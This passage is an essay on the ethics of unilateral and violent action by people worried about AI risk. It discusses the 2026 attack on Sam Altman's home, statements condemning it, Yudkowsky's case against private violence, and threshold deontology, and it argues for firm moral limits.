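Deference also has drawbacks. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act alone, and observes that readers tend to mention the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than unsuccessful ones. They also suggest that the imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have wanted Ellsberg to publish.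 But it is much harder to imagine the public voting to let a stranger decide whom to hurt on its behalf.

The curse also applies to joint efforts that any one member can spoil. For example, a single violent supporter could discredit a campaign for an AI treaty that thousands of people had worked on for years.

### Leaders who expect to lose

A head of state who is losing a war may have little reason to avoid further losses. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, analyse how citizens can control a leader who knows much more than they do about a foreign conflict. "Gambling for resurrection" means fighting on in the hope of a victory that would save the leader's career.

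For example, suppose a president can make peace now, but the country would lose a province and he would lose his office. Or he can fight for another year, with a 10% chance of winning. If he fights and loses, 50,000 more people will have died, but he will be no worse off than if he had made peace. So he prefers to gamble, even though most citizens might prefer peace. Like the gambler who does best with bold play, he gains nothing from a narrower defeat, but he is staking other people's lives.

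A pessimist who wants to save everyone doesn't have this conflict of interest. But she may see other people's losses much as the president does, because she thinks they will soon lose everything anyway. One commenter on Yudkowsky's 2022 post said that a cornered rat should always fight. Someone replied that desperate plans were more welcome if their failure didn't destroy the worlds where there was still hope.

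Worlds where a pessimistic model is wrong can determine whether an act is worthwhile, even for someone who thinks those worlds very unlikely. Suppose she is 99% sure of a model that gives humanity a 0.1% chance of survival, and thinks the chance is 50% if the model is wrong. She is considering an act that would raise the chance of survival by 0.01 percentage points if the model is right. If it is wrong, the act would lower that chance by five points by discrediting people who were making good progress. The expected gain is 0.99 × 0.01 points and the expected loss is 0.01 × 5, for a net loss of about 0.04 points, or 3.2 million lives in a population of 8 billion.

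### After the attack of April 2026

On 10 April 2026, somebody firebombed the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. No one was hurt, and police arrested a 20-year-old man. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about dangers from AI, called the attack "utterly indefensible" in the *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026).

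The campaign group PauseAI condemned all violence, intimidation and harassment in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). It said the suspect had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. According to the group's account in Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026), none of them explicitly called for violence, though one had been flagged as ambiguous. Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that another group, Stop AI, also condemned the attack, and that both groups said the suspect had never been a member.

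In 2025, a former leader of Stop AI disappeared after indicating that he might turn to violence against OpenAI. The campaigner for action on AI risk who wrote *You can't trust violence* phoned AI companies to warn their security teams. Stop AI had an explicit policy of nonviolence toward both people and property. PauseAI goes further and rejects all illegal activity, which can include nonviolent protest such as sitting in a company's doorway.

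In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, written after the attack, Yudkowsky argues that stopping one researcher or company would not stop AI, because others would buy the same chips and find the same results a little later. Stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity. A long enough delay could still be valuable, so his argument holds only if violence wouldn't cause one. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* supports him on this point, arguing that attacks would probably move talent and money to more secure places and damage the international cooperation needed to control AI.

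Yudkowsky wants an international treaty that confines the most powerful AI chips to supervised datacentres, and he thinks states should be willing to destroy an illegal datacentre with conventional weapons if diplomacy fails. He distinguishes this from private violence because people can learn what the law forbids and avoid the penalty. One reader replied that states can also be unpredictable and lawless, and that Parliament's war against Charles I drew its legitimacy from the norms it defended. Another asked what should happen if governments refuse to act, and someone answered that, from Yudkowsky's perspective, the result would be extinction, hopefully with some dignity.

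He compares private violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which wouldn't work however desperate the parent was. A commenter pointed out that the attacker probably didn't reason this way, since he may have believed Altman was helping cause the danger. The comparison is therefore less useful than the argument that other people would take Altman's place.

Yudkowsky also cites statistics showing that nonviolent movements succeed more often, at least in countries with functioning police. Readers disagreed about how strong this evidence is. One had reviewed the research on protests and was 80% confident that violent ones don't work, but only 40% confident that they backfire. Another suspected that researchers avoid publishing evidence in favour of violence and that successful movements hide their violent past. *You can't trust violence* notes that the best-known research concerns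 campaigns for independence or a change of regime, so it may be a poor guide to campaigns about a single policy.

Some supporters of faster AI development said that people who condemned the attack couldn't really believe that AI would kill everyone. This assumes that a sincere pessimist would do anything, whether or not it helped. Others said that even talking about the threat of extinction incites violence. Nate Soares rejected that claim, writing, "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (2026), and explains that because nearly everyone already agrees violence is wrong, pessimists tend to argue instead that it doesn't work. He adds that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective."

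### What if the act would work?

Arguments about side effects don't establish Mowshowitz's claim. If an act would gravely wrong an innocent person but would certainly save humanity, someone who judges only by results has no reason to refuse. Yudkowsky leaves some room for such an act. He told readers in 2022 not to take his post as a promise to play nice, and said he mostly expected to do so because no other option would be worth taking. But he also asked readers whether, even if they had a price for their ethics, they should be "that cheap". This suggests that ethics has value in itself, which only a good enough result could outweigh.

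Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Absolutists among them accept the saying, endorsed by Kant, that justice should be done though the world perish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, others adopt threshold deontology, the view that moral limits hold until the consequences of respecting them become bad enough, after which only the consequences matter. A threshold deontologist might forbid torturing one innocent person to save two others but allow it to save a thousand.

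Extinction would pass almost any threshold, so the view needs a rule for acts that have only a small chance of preventing it. Suppose the threshold is a thousand lives. An act that raises humanity's chance of survival by one in 100,000 saves 80,000 lives in expectation, so a threshold based on expected lives would allow it. Very small improvements would then be enough to cross the threshold, so moral limits would hardly ever restrain anyone working to prevent extinction. Alternatively, the threshold might require that the act be likely to prevent the disaster. The table compares these views on an act that would kill one innocent person.

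| View | It would certainly save humanity | It would add one in 100,000 | It only seems to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Allows it | Allows it | Forbids it |
| Threshold of 1,000 expected lives | Allows it | Allows it | Forbids it |
| Threshold that requires probable success | Allows it | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| Absolute limits | Forbids it | Forbids it | Forbids it |

Yudkowsky's line about the consequences of failure best fits the view that bad odds make moral limits firmer, because breaking them can never be justified if humanity would still almost certainly die.

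Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, since nobody can explain why it should be a thousand lives and not nine hundred. It can also have strange results. If the threshold is a thousand and 999 people are in danger, a person might be able to justify killing an innocent to save them by first endangering one more. Requiring probable success creates a similar problem, because a very small change in probability could make a forbidden act permissible.

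In practice, a person can rarely tell whether an act would raise the odds by one in 100,000 or only seems to help. Suppose that when people feel sure a forbidden act would help, they are right one time in ten, and that the act does as much good when they are right as harm when they are wrong. Someone who acts whenever she feels sure will do nine times as much harm as good. She can't pick out the one good case by how sure she feels, because she feels sure in all ten. So even if she cares only about results, she does better with a firm rule against such acts.

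The usual objection is that following a rule is irrational when breaking it would do more good. This objection is weak against someone who can't recognize those occasions, but it applies if she somehow can. A rule based on results also doesn't explain why the person she harms has a complaint against her in particular. If she killed someone and saved the world, his family could still say she had wronged him.

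Deontologists can explain the complaint by saying that people have a right not to be used for others' benefit without their consent. If they do, a person doesn't lose that right because someone else has concluded that he will probably be dead in ten years. Someone can also refuse to harm him out of concern for him, without thinking about her own innocence. This answers critics who think that caring about moral limits is self-absorbed because it means staying innocent while the world gets worse. Yudkowsky's talk of dignity invites that criticism, especially when he promises personal points to anyone who helps.
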